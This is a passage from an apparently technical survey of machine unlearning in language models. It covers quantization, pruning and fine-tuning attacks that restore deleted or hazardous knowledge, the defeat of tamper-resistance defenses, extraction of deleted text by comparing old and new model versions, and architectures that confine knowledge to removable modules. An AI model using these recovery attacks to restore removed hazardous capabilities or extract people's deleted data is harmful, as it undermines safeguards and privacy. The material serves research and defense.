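| Method | After unlearning | 8-bit | 4-bit | Smallest 20% set to zero | Smallest 30% set to zero |
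|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.672 | 0.979 | 0.938 |
| SimNPO | 0.088 | 0.096 | 0.210 | 0.333 | 0.935 |
| RMU | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.649 | 0.963 | 0.940 |

In this case, setting weights to zero restores almost all of the deleted data. Unlearning had left the stored answers in place and added a correction that suppressed them, and much of that correction was in the smallest weights. In one type of matrix, 76% of the weights that the gradient difference method had changed most were among the smallest 10%. The replication used the second codebase in which Yuan and Yuan found the rounding problem, and that problem could account for this pattern. The replication gives no scores for a compressed reference model, but Zhang and colleagues' reference model barely changed under 4-bit quantization.

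Pruning also reversed most of the drop in one model's general score. Gradient difference had lowered the score from about 0.65, the reference's level, to 0.47, and setting 20% of the weights to zero raised it to 0.64. A developer who pruned this model to save memory and then checked only its general ability would have seen an improvement.

Fine-tuning, rounding and pruning each lead to one particular model near the unlearned one. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 187 papers, argue that a test should cover the whole neighbourhood. In symbols, if R(W) measures how much of the deleted data a model with weights W reveals, the test should look at

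max R(W_unlearned + δ) over all changes δ of length at most η

and compare the result with the same maximum for the retrained reference. They tried recovery attacks with η = 0.4 on image classifiers that had unlearned one class of CIFAR-10. Gradient ascent and a method based on influence functions (estimates of how each training example affects the weights) both departed clearly from the reference under attack. Simple fine-tuning did not. The setting was unusual, because the researchers had first altered the pictures in that class to make them hard to learn from. It shows that two models can look equally forgetful and have very different neighbours, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens in language models.

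A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Siddiqui and colleagues' classifiers recovered almost completely after fine-tuning but not at all when their weights were rounded.

### How much of the recovery is genuine

Many of these results may overstate recovery because they rely on multiple-choice tests, which give a model credit for the right letter even if it cannot explain the answer. Hu and colleagues found that a model unlearned with RMU soon did well again on multiple-choice questions, but they could not get it to complete sentences from the forgotten material.

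A small 2026 study fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B that six methods had made to unlearn part of WMDP, the benchmark of dangerous knowledge. Fine-tuning on school mathematics, which contains none of that knowledge, raised the RMU version's score from 28% to 70%, compared with 73% for the original model. But the gain did not always reflect specific memories. With gradient difference, the score rose from 26% to 54%, while the score on a test of general knowledge rose from 25% to 55%. Unlearning had badly damaged that whole model, and fine-tuning repaired it generally.

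In another attack the study tested, the attacker compares the unlearned model with the original to find one direction, then removes it from the unlearned model's activations. This raised the RMU version's score to 54%. The author read a sample of the answers that had changed and found that only 40% of the newly correct ones came with reasoning that supported them, compared with 47% for a variant of RMU. In the rest, the reasoning contradicted itself, made no sense or did not support the chosen letter.

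For comparison, when the same models answered a question correctly both before and after the attack, 60–63% of the answers had sound reasoning. Much of the nonsense was therefore a side effect of unlearning. If 40% of the RMU version's 26-point gain was genuine, the attack recovered about 10 points of knowledge. That is far less than the benchmark gain, but a developer who had promised to remove the knowledge would still have failed to do so.

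The objection is much weaker when the deleted data are exact names or long passages, because a model cannot produce "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" or half a paragraph of a novel by picking the right letter in a multiple-choice question. For facts and skills, testers should ask for free-form answers, subtract the reference's score and also report general ability.

### Training against tampering

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) introduced TAR, a method meant to make unlearning harder to undo. It starts from a model that has already unlearned the data and repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes it. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model still performs badly on the unwanted material after the simulated attack.

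But a real attacker can choose a different attack. According to Deeb and Roger, TAR fails against fine-tuning methods that train only a small number of extra weights, such as LoRA. They attacked a similar defence, RepNoise, themselves, and after trying many learning rates and training lengths, they reached the same accuracy as by fine-tuning the original model. A later re-evaluation led by Princeton researchers found that small changes to the test could make such defences look far more durable than they were. TAR added no resistance in Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers, but its inventors had designed it for language models.

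Even if the defence worked against every known attack, it would only make the data harder to reach, and the model could pass a relearning test with the data still in its weights.

### Moving the weights further away

If the weights are too close to the original model's, the developer can move them further away. Zhang and colleagues did this by using larger learning rates on the parts of the model most involved with the forget set. This protected well against recovery by 4-bit quantization. But with one of the four methods, the model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

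Newer unlearning methods may hold up better under compression. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the 4-bit unlearned model reproduced less of both the books and the news articles than a 4-bit version of the retrained reference did. *KUDA* (2026) also reports no consistent recovery after quantization. These results do not establish how the models would respond to fine-tuning.

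Siddiqui and colleagues tested how well changing the weights prevents relearning. Their simplest method adds random noise to every weight, then trains the network on the retain set to repair the damage. Another rewards distance from the original weights during this training. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods. But the most resistant networks were the least accurate on new pictures, and nobody knows how well the result carries over to large language models. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) takes a related approach, repeatedly mixing the weights with new random ones.

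The distance between a model's old and new weights is a useful warning sign, but it cannot prove that data was removed. For example, a developer could shuffle the neurons in every feed-forward layer, keeping each key vector with its value vector. Most of the weights would be far from their old values, yet the model would compute exactly the same outputs and hold the same data.

Recovery may also depend on which patterns in a model's activations the unlearning changes. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that unlearning mainly alters the dominant patterns, which fine-tuning easily restores. Its method alters minor patterns instead, and attacks recover less of what was removed.

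### Copying the behaviour into a new network

A developer can also discard the old weights. In distillation, the developer trains a second model, the student, to imitate the outputs of the first. If the student starts from random weights, it can learn only what those outputs reveal.

Lee and colleagues' experiment on English and Korean supports this, because the student that started from random weights learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only reference did. Much of the knowledge that unlearning had only hidden should therefore not carry over when the unlearned model is distilled into a network with random weights.

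Training a new network takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried mixing the unlearned model's weights with random noise and using the damaged copy as the student. More noise gave better protection but required more training to restore the model's abilities. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest version resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, with 60–80% of the compute.

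The result of distillation depends on which outputs the student copies. The student usually learns from the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the most likely one. If the unlearned model outputs "I don't know" but still gives "florist" a much higher probability than other occupations, the student can learn that preference too. A developer would need to compare the full probabilities with a reference before distilling, and then test the student with the same attacks used on any other unlearned model.

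## What earlier copies and the pattern of zeros give away

Suppose a developer deletes a biography from a model perfectly, by retraining from scratch without it. The new file is the retrained reference, so an attack on that file alone can recover only what the remaining training data reveals. But if an earlier version is already public, people can keep using that version, which still holds the biography. They can also compare the two versions, and the differences point to what the developer removed.

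### Subtracting one average from another

A company publishes the average salary of a five-person team, which is 60 (in thousands). One member asks the company to delete their salary, and it publishes the average of the other four, which is 45. Neither average reveals anyone's salary, but someone who has both can subtract one total from the other:

5 × 60 − 4 × 45 = 300 − 180 = 120

The company's deletion meets the standard of the retrained reference, because the company would have published the same 45 if the fifth salary had never been in the data. The subtraction works because the deletion was exact.

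How closely the deleted salary can be recovered depends on how the averages are rounded, how many employees there are, and how many leave at once. If the company rounds both averages to the nearest whole number, the deleted salary could be anywhere from 115.5 to 124.5. With 5,000 employees, the same rounding would give a margin of about 5,000 either way, which hides the salary. If two people leave together, the subtraction gives only the sum of their salaries.

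A deletion can also expose someone who did not ask for one, as Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*. Suppose the five salaries are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 120, and the company publishes the median, which is 50. After the deletion, the two middle values are 40 and 50. If the company always reports the lower one, it publishes 40, another team member's salary.

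They also prove that, for some tasks, an attacker who controls a few records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by deleting those records one at a time. A simpler version of the attack needs many more records. Suppose a service counts how often each ID number occurs in its data, then publishes how many of those counts leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The attacker has planted copies of every ID in multiples of three and wants to know how many IDs in some group belong to real users.

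1. The attacker deletes two planted copies of each ID in the group. The number of planted copies now leaves a remainder of 1.
2. If a real user has the ID as well, the remainder is 2. The published count is therefore the number of real users in the group.
3. The attacker deletes one more copy of each ID, which resets the remainders, and repeats the process with another group.

With enough of these counts, an attacker can identify nearly every user, even if the service adds a little noise to each count. The task is artificial, and the attack needs a new release after each round of deletions, which nobody offers for a large language model. But the attack shows that perfect retraining does not protect the people who stay in the data. The researchers propose a definition that does protect them, but it still allows exact sums, so it would not protect the person who earns 120.

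### Reconstructing a record from two linear models

Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, applied the same idea to linear regression, which predicts an outcome such as income from a weighted sum of facts about a person. Let x be the deleted person's record, written as a list of numbers, and y their outcome. Let β⁺ be the model's weights before the deletion and β⁻ the weights after full retraining. Then

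C · (β⁺ − β⁻) = (y − x · β⁻) · x

The matrix C summarises how the facts vary together in the original training data. The bracket is a single number, the new model's error on the deleted person. Multiplying the change in the weights by C therefore gives the person's whole record, scaled by that number. The model's constant term acts as an entry equal to 1 in everyone's record, so the attacker can use it to undo the scaling.

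The salary example is the simplest case. The constant is the only entry, C is 5, and the weights are the two averages. The left side is 5 × (60 − 45) = 75, and the right side is 120 − 45 = 75.

An attacker does not know C, but can estimate it from data on other people from the same population. Bertran and colleagues tested this on US census survey data from three states. They deleted one record at a time, retrained the model in full, and reconstructed the deleted records almost perfectly. The models were poor, explaining only about 30% of the variation in income. A standard attack with access to just one of them could barely tell whether a given person was in the training data, so the risk came from publishing a second model.

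The formula is only approximate for other kinds of model. The attack still recovered recognisable pictures from simple image classifiers, but against some income classifiers it did no better than choosing the public record whose prediction had changed most.

The attack relies on both models being the best possible fit to their data, so that only the deletion can explain the difference between them. But when large neural networks are trained from different random starting weights, their final weights differ even on the same data, which hides the effect of one record. Approximate unlearning may reveal more, because it starts from the old weights and most of the change comes from training on the forget set.

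### Extracting text by comparing two language models

With language models, an attacker can compare the outputs instead of the weights. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, which they later retitled *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*. For each possible next token, the attacker combines the probabilities from the two models:

log q = log p_new + w · (log p_old − log p_new)

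With w = 1 this is just the old model. A larger w exaggerates whatever the old model favours more than the new one does. For example, suppose the models complete a sentence about the invented novelist's father, and w is 2:

| Next word | Old model | New model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| teacher | 40% | 50% | 14% |
| florist | 30% | 5% | 78% |
| architect | 30% | 45% | 9% |

The old model would have output "teacher", but the comparison gives "florist", the word whose probability fell most. To avoid nonsense, the attacker ignores tokens to which the old model gives an extremely low probability.

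Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B, on several collections of text. To delete a tenth of a collection exactly, they fine-tuned the original pretrained model again on the rest. The attacker knew the first half of each deleted passage, or the question for TOFU, and tried to recover the remainder. The table shows how often the output contained every word of the remainder in the right order.

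| Deleted text | Model | New version only | Old version only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles | Llama 2 | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU answers | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU answers | Llama 2 | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama 2 | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Another test used 1,000 invented medical records and an attacker who knew details such as a patient's name and date of birth. The attacker recovered 14% of the deleted records in full from the old version, 21% from both versions together, and none from the new version alone.

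The deletion worked in the sense that the new version alone revealed almost nothing. With Llama 2, most of the leak came from the old version, and comparing the two versions added only a few percentage points. With Phi-1.5, the comparison at least roughly doubled the amount recovered, except on TOFU. The gain was largest when the old version had memorised the text moderately well, and it shrank with further training.

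These figures do not measure how much of the gain depends on the deletion. An attacker could also compare the old version with the public pretrained model, which contains no information about who asked for removal. If that comparison worked equally well, releasing the new version would have added little to the risk for someone whose text the attacker is already looking for.

The new version does help an attacker who doesn't know what the developer deleted. The attacker can compute the probability of many candidate texts under both versions and look for the texts whose probability fell most. This has no equivalent in the salary example, because everyone can see that one person has left but not what anyone earned.

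Wu and colleagues tried to defend against extraction by adding unrelated text to the retraining data, up to ten times as much as they had deleted, but extraction fell only slightly. Adding random noise to the training steps reduced extraction more, but the amount needed ruined most of what the model had learned from the remaining text.

Old versions are often easy to find, since people keep copies of models that they have fine-tuned or built into products. Some developers also publish them. For example, OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, comes with checkpoints saved throughout its training. Checkpoints saved after the model trained on the unwanted document still hold it. Earlier checkpoints are harmless, and *Revisiting the Past* (2025) uses them for unlearning.

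### Zeros as a list of deletions

A single file can also reveal a deletion. In the NULLs model that Ghosal and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, an article's title determines which 100 of the 8,000 sinks in a layer belong to it. If the developer zeroes those sinks before release, anyone can generate the mask for a title and check whether all 100 are zero, without needing an older version of the model, any prompts or the article's text. Wikipedia's titles are public, so someone could check all six million and list the deleted articles. If people had asked for the removal of articles about themselves, the list would identify them.

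Some remaining articles will look deleted by chance, because each of their sinks also belonged to a deleted article. After n deletions, a share of about f = 1 − (79/80)^n of the sinks are zero, and the chance that all 100 sinks of a remaining article are zero is roughly f^100.

| Articles deleted | Share of sinks that are zero | Remaining articles that look deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 50% | None |
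| 100 | 72% | None |
| 183 | 90% | About 150 |
| 250 | 96% | About 70,000 |
| 500 | 99.8% | About 5 million |

These figures are for one layer. If the generator chooses different sinks in each layer, checking several layers would remove most of the false matches. The zeros identify the deleted articles almost perfectly as long as the other articles have a useful number of sinks left. By the time there are enough zeros to hide which articles were deleted, the model has lost nearly everything specific to any article.

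The developer could hide the pattern in several ways, each with a cost:

- **Secret seeds.** The developer would still have to publish the masks of the remaining articles in some form, and a missing entry is as revealing as a row of zeros.
- **Random numbers instead of zeros.** These would add noise whenever another article used the same sinks, and they might still look different from trained weights.
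- **Decoys.** The developer could also zero the sinks of some articles that nobody asked to remove. This gives people deniability, but every decoy destroys more of what the model knows.
- **Zeroing or retraining the whole pool.** Every title then looks the same, but the developer either loses the details of every article or needs the training data.

### History independence

Computer scientists faced this problem long before language models. Microsoft Word once had a "Fast Save" option that added a list of recent edits to the end of a document instead of rewriting the whole file. A recipient could use the list to recover earlier versions. *Anti-Persistence on Persistent Storage* (Bender, Berry and colleagues, 2016) reports that 10–30% of the Word documents online contained such data.

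Naor and Teague (2001), in *Anti-persistence*, studied ways of storing data that avoid this. A data structure is history independent if its representation in memory reveals only its current contents, and nothing about how they came about. In symbols, if two sequences of insertions and deletions S₁ and S₂ end with the same contents, then

Memory(S₁) has the same distribution as Memory(S₂).

A guest list written in ink fails this test because crossing out a name leaves a mark. Retyping the list in alphabetical order after every change would fix this, because the page would look the same whether or not the name had ever been there.

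*Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2022) connects this property to unlearning. The training data are the contents and the model is the representation, so a model should reveal no more than the retrained reference. A zeroed NULLs model does not meet this standard. The deleted article's sinks are empty, but they would not be in the retrained reference, because other articles use them too. Anyone can therefore tell the two files apart, even if the models give the same answers.

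History independence does not protect deleted data from someone who has an older copy. Its strong form covers an observer who looks at the memory several times, but that observer still sees the contents each time. For example, someone who reads the guest list on Monday and again on Friday can tell which names were removed.

The remaining data can also reveal what the developer deleted. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) warns that people may request deletion because of something they saw in an earlier release. Suppose Bob leaves a message board only if Alice's post mentions him, and otherwise Charlie leaves. After Alice deletes her post, someone who knows this rule can check who is still there to tell whether she mentioned Bob. A board rebuilt from scratch from the remaining posts would reveal the same thing. A separate guarantee for each release is therefore not enough, and the developer needs a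 bound that covers all the releases together.

Cohen, Smith and colleagues distinguish two possible aims of a right to deletion. Under *confidentiality*, nobody else should be able to tell that Alice's data were ever there. This rules out a public message board, because other people can read what she posts. Under *control*, the operator must stop depending on Alice's data after she deletes them, except where the data have already affected other people. For example, if Bob copied her post, his copy can stay. An open-weight developer can offer control over its own future releases, but not confidentiality for data in a model that people have already downloaded.

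### Withdrawing a model that people have already downloaded

A developer can stop distributing the old version, but this may achieve little, as the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that they had found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset of billions of images. Developers had trained the Stable Diffusion models on parts of this dataset.

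LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, took it down and published a cleaned version in August 2024. This did not change models that developers had already trained. ABC News reported in *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* that David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, called for the "tainted models" to be withdrawn. That week Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Runway described this as a planned retirement of research models that it no longer maintained.

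By then the model was nearly two years old. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports more than six million downloads from Hugging Face in the previous month, though such counts can include repeat downloads. The model was still available on Civitai, another sharing site, along with hundreds of models derived from it. Someone later put a copy back on Hugging Face, where its page, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, describes it as an archival re-upload.

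Announcing a withdrawal in advance can prompt people to make copies. In May 2025 Civitai said it would ban models made to depict real people and gave uploaders a short time before removal. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models and upload them to Hugging Face.

Withdrawing a model still makes it harder to find, and companies may avoid a model that its developer has disowned. But a developer who deletes someone's data from the next version should assume that an attacker can get the previous one.

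### What European law asks for

The right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR applies only in certain cases, for example if people withdraw their consent or if an organisation has used their data unlawfully. It also has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. An organisation that has made the data public must take reasonable steps to tell others who are processing the data about the request. Which steps are reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost, and the organisation does not have to retrieve every copy.

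This applies to a weights file only if the file contains personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not store any. But that December, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, held in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that information about people can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights. It said authorities have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

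For a model to count as anonymous, the chance of extracting personal data about people in the training data from the model itself must be insignificant, and so must the chance of obtaining such data through queries. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The first condition matters most for open weights. A model that still contains a fact but doesn't reveal it in response to queries might meet the second condition and fail the first, so a mask would be weak evidence of anonymity.

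If a developer used personal data unlawfully, authorities can fine the developer or order it to erase the data concerned. If it cannot erase only those data, they can order it to erase the whole training set or the model itself, if this is proportionate. They may consider whether retraining would correct the violation, and what is technically and financially feasible. The EDPB also mentions techniques that try to remove or suppress personal data after training, but as safeguards beyond what the law requires. It does not say that suppressing an answer satisfies a request for erasure.

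These rules leave a lot open. Lölfing, a technology lawyer, counted 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might" in the opinion, and predicted in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* that national authorities would diverge. A September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice may add to the uncertainty. It held that data with the names replaced by codes can be personal data for one recipient but not another, depending on whether the recipient can identify the people. The case was not about AI, but a company could try to argue that a model is personal data only for those who can extract something from it.

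The opinion also covers organisations that use a model someone else developed. If the model still contains personal data, they should check whether the developer obtained the data lawfully and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. A company that keeps using an old version after such a finding would therefore have to justify it. A hobbyist who keeps the old file for private use would not have to, because the GDPR does not apply to purely personal activities.

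## Models built so that knowledge can be cut out

A developer who expects to remove some material later can assign it to a separate part of the model before training, then leave that part out of the released file. This avoids searching a finished model for the right weights, but it works only if training keeps the material in that part.

NULLs assign sinks to single sources, but the sinks overlap, so zeroing one article's sinks damages many other articles. The designs in this section give each subject, fact or picture a separate part of the model. To remove the knowledge, some designs mask that part, some zero it, and others physically cut it out.

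### Confining a subject to its own weights

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a few neurons and attention heads in every layer for one subject. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking, handles the training text in three ways. If the subject is biology, the rules are as follows:

| Training text | Weights in use | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
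| Labelled as something else | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

For a biology text, the software calculates the usual change to every weight, then discards the changes to the shared weights. Under the second rule, the rest of the model is trained without the reserved weights so that it does not come to depend on them, a problem that occurred in an earlier attempt by Ghosal and colleagues. After training, the developer sets all the reserved weights to zero.

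Gradient routing, an earlier method, blocked the training signal at the activations instead of at the weights. This distorted the updates to all the other weights and still let the unwanted text alter the matrices that hold the value vectors.

The main test used a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They set these reserved weights to zero and compared the model with two others trained on filtered data. One had seen no biology articles, and the other had also seen no articles on medicine, chemistry or the environment. At any given level of general ability, the zeroed model predicted biology text worse than both, because articles on other subjects contain some biology too, and a filtered model learns it in its ordinary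 weights. However, training took about 5–6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. In their design, GRAM, each feed-forward layer has a large core and one small module per subject:

output(x) = core(x) + Σ_i m_i · module_i(x)

Here m_i is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. They trained a model with 800 million weights and four modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp (a stand-in for a company's private code). Turning the modules on or off in different combinations gives 16 models from one training run.

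Roland and colleagues designed GRAM mainly for a company that serves different users from one model, so in their experiments the modules stay in place and the software masks them. For an open release, they suggest removing the modules first. Otherwise a downloader could turn them back on, which restored the capability to the level of an ordinary model in the researchers' tests.

GRAM also confines its subjects less strictly than Selective Gradient Masking does. In the 800-million-weight model, about half of the training batches on virology changed the core as well as the virology module. This makes the model better at virology when the module is on, but separates the module's knowledge from the core less well. The module is active during those batches and may absorb most of what the model learns from them, much as the sinks do in NULLs, but a file without the module still contains core weights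 that virology text directly altered.

### Text that nobody labelled

Both designs depend on labels, which are never complete for a large training set. When a filter misses a document, the model learns from it like any other. One might expect Selective Gradient Masking to fail in the same way, because unlabelled text can change every weight.

To measure how much gets through, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove, and deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. They defined leakage as

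leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabelled Spanish tokens in training

In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After zeroing, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it. Dividing 965,000 by 144 million gives a leakage of about 0.007. For filtering, leakage is 1 by definition. In the largest model, with 64 million weights, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, but it was higher in smaller models.

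The likely reason is that the reserved weights specialise early. Once they have been trained on the labelled Spanish, the model relies mainly on them for any Spanish text, so most of the learning from unlabelled Spanish also happens there. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring how much each kind of text changed each group of weights. Spanish changed the reserved weights far more than English did. However, it changed the shared weights almost as much as English did, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. The researchers suspect that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

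GRAM showed a similar advantage over filtering when Roland and colleagues hid the labels of half the training data. They scored how well each model handled the removed subjects, on a scale where an ordinary model scores 1 and lower is better. GRAM scored 0.60 and filtering scored 0.85.

These results are averages over a whole subject. They are useful to a developer who wants a model to be bad at virology, but they don't rule out that the shared weights store a passage from one unlabelled document that was repeated many times in training. In the Spanish experiment, Shilov and colleagues also let Spanish text train the embeddings, the vectors through which tokens enter the model, because Spanish has many tokens that English lacks. The embeddings were not among the reserved weights, so zeroing those weights did not remove what the embeddings had learned from Spanish text.

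### Measuring removal in units of training

The scale in that last comparison is Roland and colleagues' compute ratio. They first train a baseline, an ordinary model, on all the data and record how its loss on each subject falls during training. For any other model, they then ask how much of that training the baseline needed to do equally well:

compute ratio = baseline training needed to match the model's loss / baseline training needed to reach its own final loss

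A model has a compute ratio of 0.4 on virology if it finishes training as good at virology as the baseline was 40% of the way through training.

A model rarely scores close to zero on a subject that has been removed. In a small experiment with children's stories, a model trained with the stories about deadlines filtered out still scored 0.65 on them, because it had learned most of what it needed from the other stories. GRAM scored 0.61 with its deadline module off. The removal worked, because GRAM did no better than the filtered model. The 0.61 does not mean that 61% of the topic survived.

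Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. As the models grew, both filtered models and GRAM fell further behind the baseline on the removed subjects but stayed close to it on general text. This is probably because small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can learn from any text, while large models learn more that is specific to a subject. The researchers did only one run at each of the two largest sizes. GRAM's virology score at 5 billion weights was out of line with the rest, which they attribute to their training settings.

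### Fine-tuning the cut model

Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their Wikipedia models on an equal mix of biology and other text until the models predicted biology text as well as a model that had never lost its knowledge of biology. Each fine-tuning step included 260,000 tokens of biology text.

| Model | Steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
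| Trained without biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Trained without biology and related articles | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking, zeroed | 350 | 92 million |

The zeroed model relearned biology about as slowly as the filtered models, which had seen hardly any, whereas RMU had left most of that knowledge in place.

The zeroed model's resistance may be partly due to general weakness, since it was slightly worse at ordinary text than the filtered models. Shilov and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match the zeroed model's general ability. Towards the end of fine-tuning, the zeroed model behaved like the one trained without biology articles, so the removal was about as durable as leaving out the labelled articles.

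Roland and colleagues tested GRAM against a much weaker attack. They fine-tuned on 512 sequences per removed subject, about half a million tokens, or as much text as Shilov and colleagues used in two steps. They call this a "limited adversary" and expect anyone with more data to recover part of the capability, even from a filtered model. The attack undid most of the effect of MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied after training, but GRAM resisted it about as well as filtering did.

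The attacker's budget also stayed the same at every model size. It was a little over 1% of the roughly 40 million tokens per subject used to train the 800-million-weight model. If training data grew in proportion to model size, the same budget would be about 0.2% for a 5-billion-weight model. Larger models resisted the attack better, but partly because the attack shrank relative to the model. The results therefore don't show how a 5-billion-weight model would fare against someone with 50 million tokens of cybersecurity papers.

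Both studies used small models and judged them mostly by how well they predicted text. Shilov and colleagues' models were too weak to get meaningful scores on tests such as WMDP. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

These methods have to be in place from the start of training, but *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) adapted them to models that already exist. Its method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each feed-forward layer consists of many small networks called experts. A router scores the experts for every token and runs only the highest-scoring few. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, it picks 8 out of 256.

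REX adds eight new experts to every layer and tries to move the hazardous knowledge into them:

1. Count how often the router picks each expert for hazardous text and for general text, and find the eight experts with the largest difference.
2. Copy those eight. The copies become the new experts.
3. Scale down the originals by a fixed factor.
4. Train the model further. Hazardous text changes only the new experts, and general text runs without them and changes only the old ones. Extra terms in the loss teach the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and to keep other text away.
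5. Cut the new experts out of the file, along with the rows of the router that select them.

Step 3 scales down the original experts as a compromise between zeroing them and leaving them at full strength. Zeroing would ensure that nothing remained in them, but the model also uses them for general text, and Jin and colleagues report that zeroing them would severely damage its general ability. At full strength, the originals would compete with the copies for the same text, and moving the knowledge would take far more training. Scaling erases nothing by itself, because anyone can reverse it by dividing by the same factor. The training that follows has to remove the knowledge. In that training, the original experts are trained only on general text and gradually lose what they no longer use.

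These models lose only some of the knowledge meant to be cut out. The table shows the scores of Qwen3.5 and two other models on the biology part of WMDP, where guessing scores 25%.

| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts cut out | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Cut out, then cleaned up with RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Fine-tuned with the experts attached, then cut | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
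| Cut and cleaned up, then fine-tuned | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% |

The second row shows why REX needs a cleanup step. Some hazardous knowledge stayed in the old experts, and some was in the attention layers and other shared weights, which the training in step 4 did not change. The cleanup uses RMU, which was easy to undo in earlier experiments.

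Cutting out the new experts does remove something specific. Jin and colleagues found that removing them from Intern-S2 lowered its score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen old experts lowered it only to 78.9%. Putting the new experts back into the cleaned-up Qwen3.5 raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%.

In the main result, ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of instructions, with life-science material left out, raised the REX version of Qwen3.5 from 32.4% to 42.8%. It raised the version made with RMU alone, the best of nine rival methods on that model, from 44.1% to 78.3%. However, the two models were treated differently. For REX, the researchers reattached the new experts, fine-tuned the complete model and then cut the experts out again. The router kept sending biology text to those experts, so cutting them out removed most of what the model had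 learned or regained about biology.

Only the developer can do that, because the public model does not include the experts. Jin and colleagues also ran the test starting from the public model, and the score was 63.0%. That is 15 points better than RMU alone, but almost exactly the score from before the cleanup. Intern-S2 shows the same pattern, which suggests that fine-tuning undid the cleanup but not the effect of the cut. The cleanup held up better in Gemma 4.

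For an open release, then, 63.0% is the relevant figure, and someone who fine-tuned on biology text could probably exceed it. The 42.8% figure is instead relevant to whether a developer can keep improving a model without bringing the hazardous knowledge back into the public version.

Other abilities declined moderately. Qwen3.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models, biology and health subjects accounted for more than half of the loss, although they make up only 15% of the questions.

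### Facts in a database

A developer can also keep facts out of the network altogether. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained what later papers call limited-memory language models, which look facts up in a database. Each fact has the form

(entity, relation) → value

so the biography of the invented novelist might supply (the novelist, father's occupation) → florist. Before training, another model marks such facts in the text and inserts a lookup in front of each one. The model still reads the word "florist" during training, but the loss skips it. Predicting the word earns nothing, so the model learns to ask the database instead.

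Zhao and colleagues extracted 54.6 million facts from Wikipedia in this way. To make the model forget a fact, the developer physically removes its entry, which takes no training. On the TOFU benchmark of fictional authors, a statistical test showed no significant difference between the resulting model and the retrained reference.

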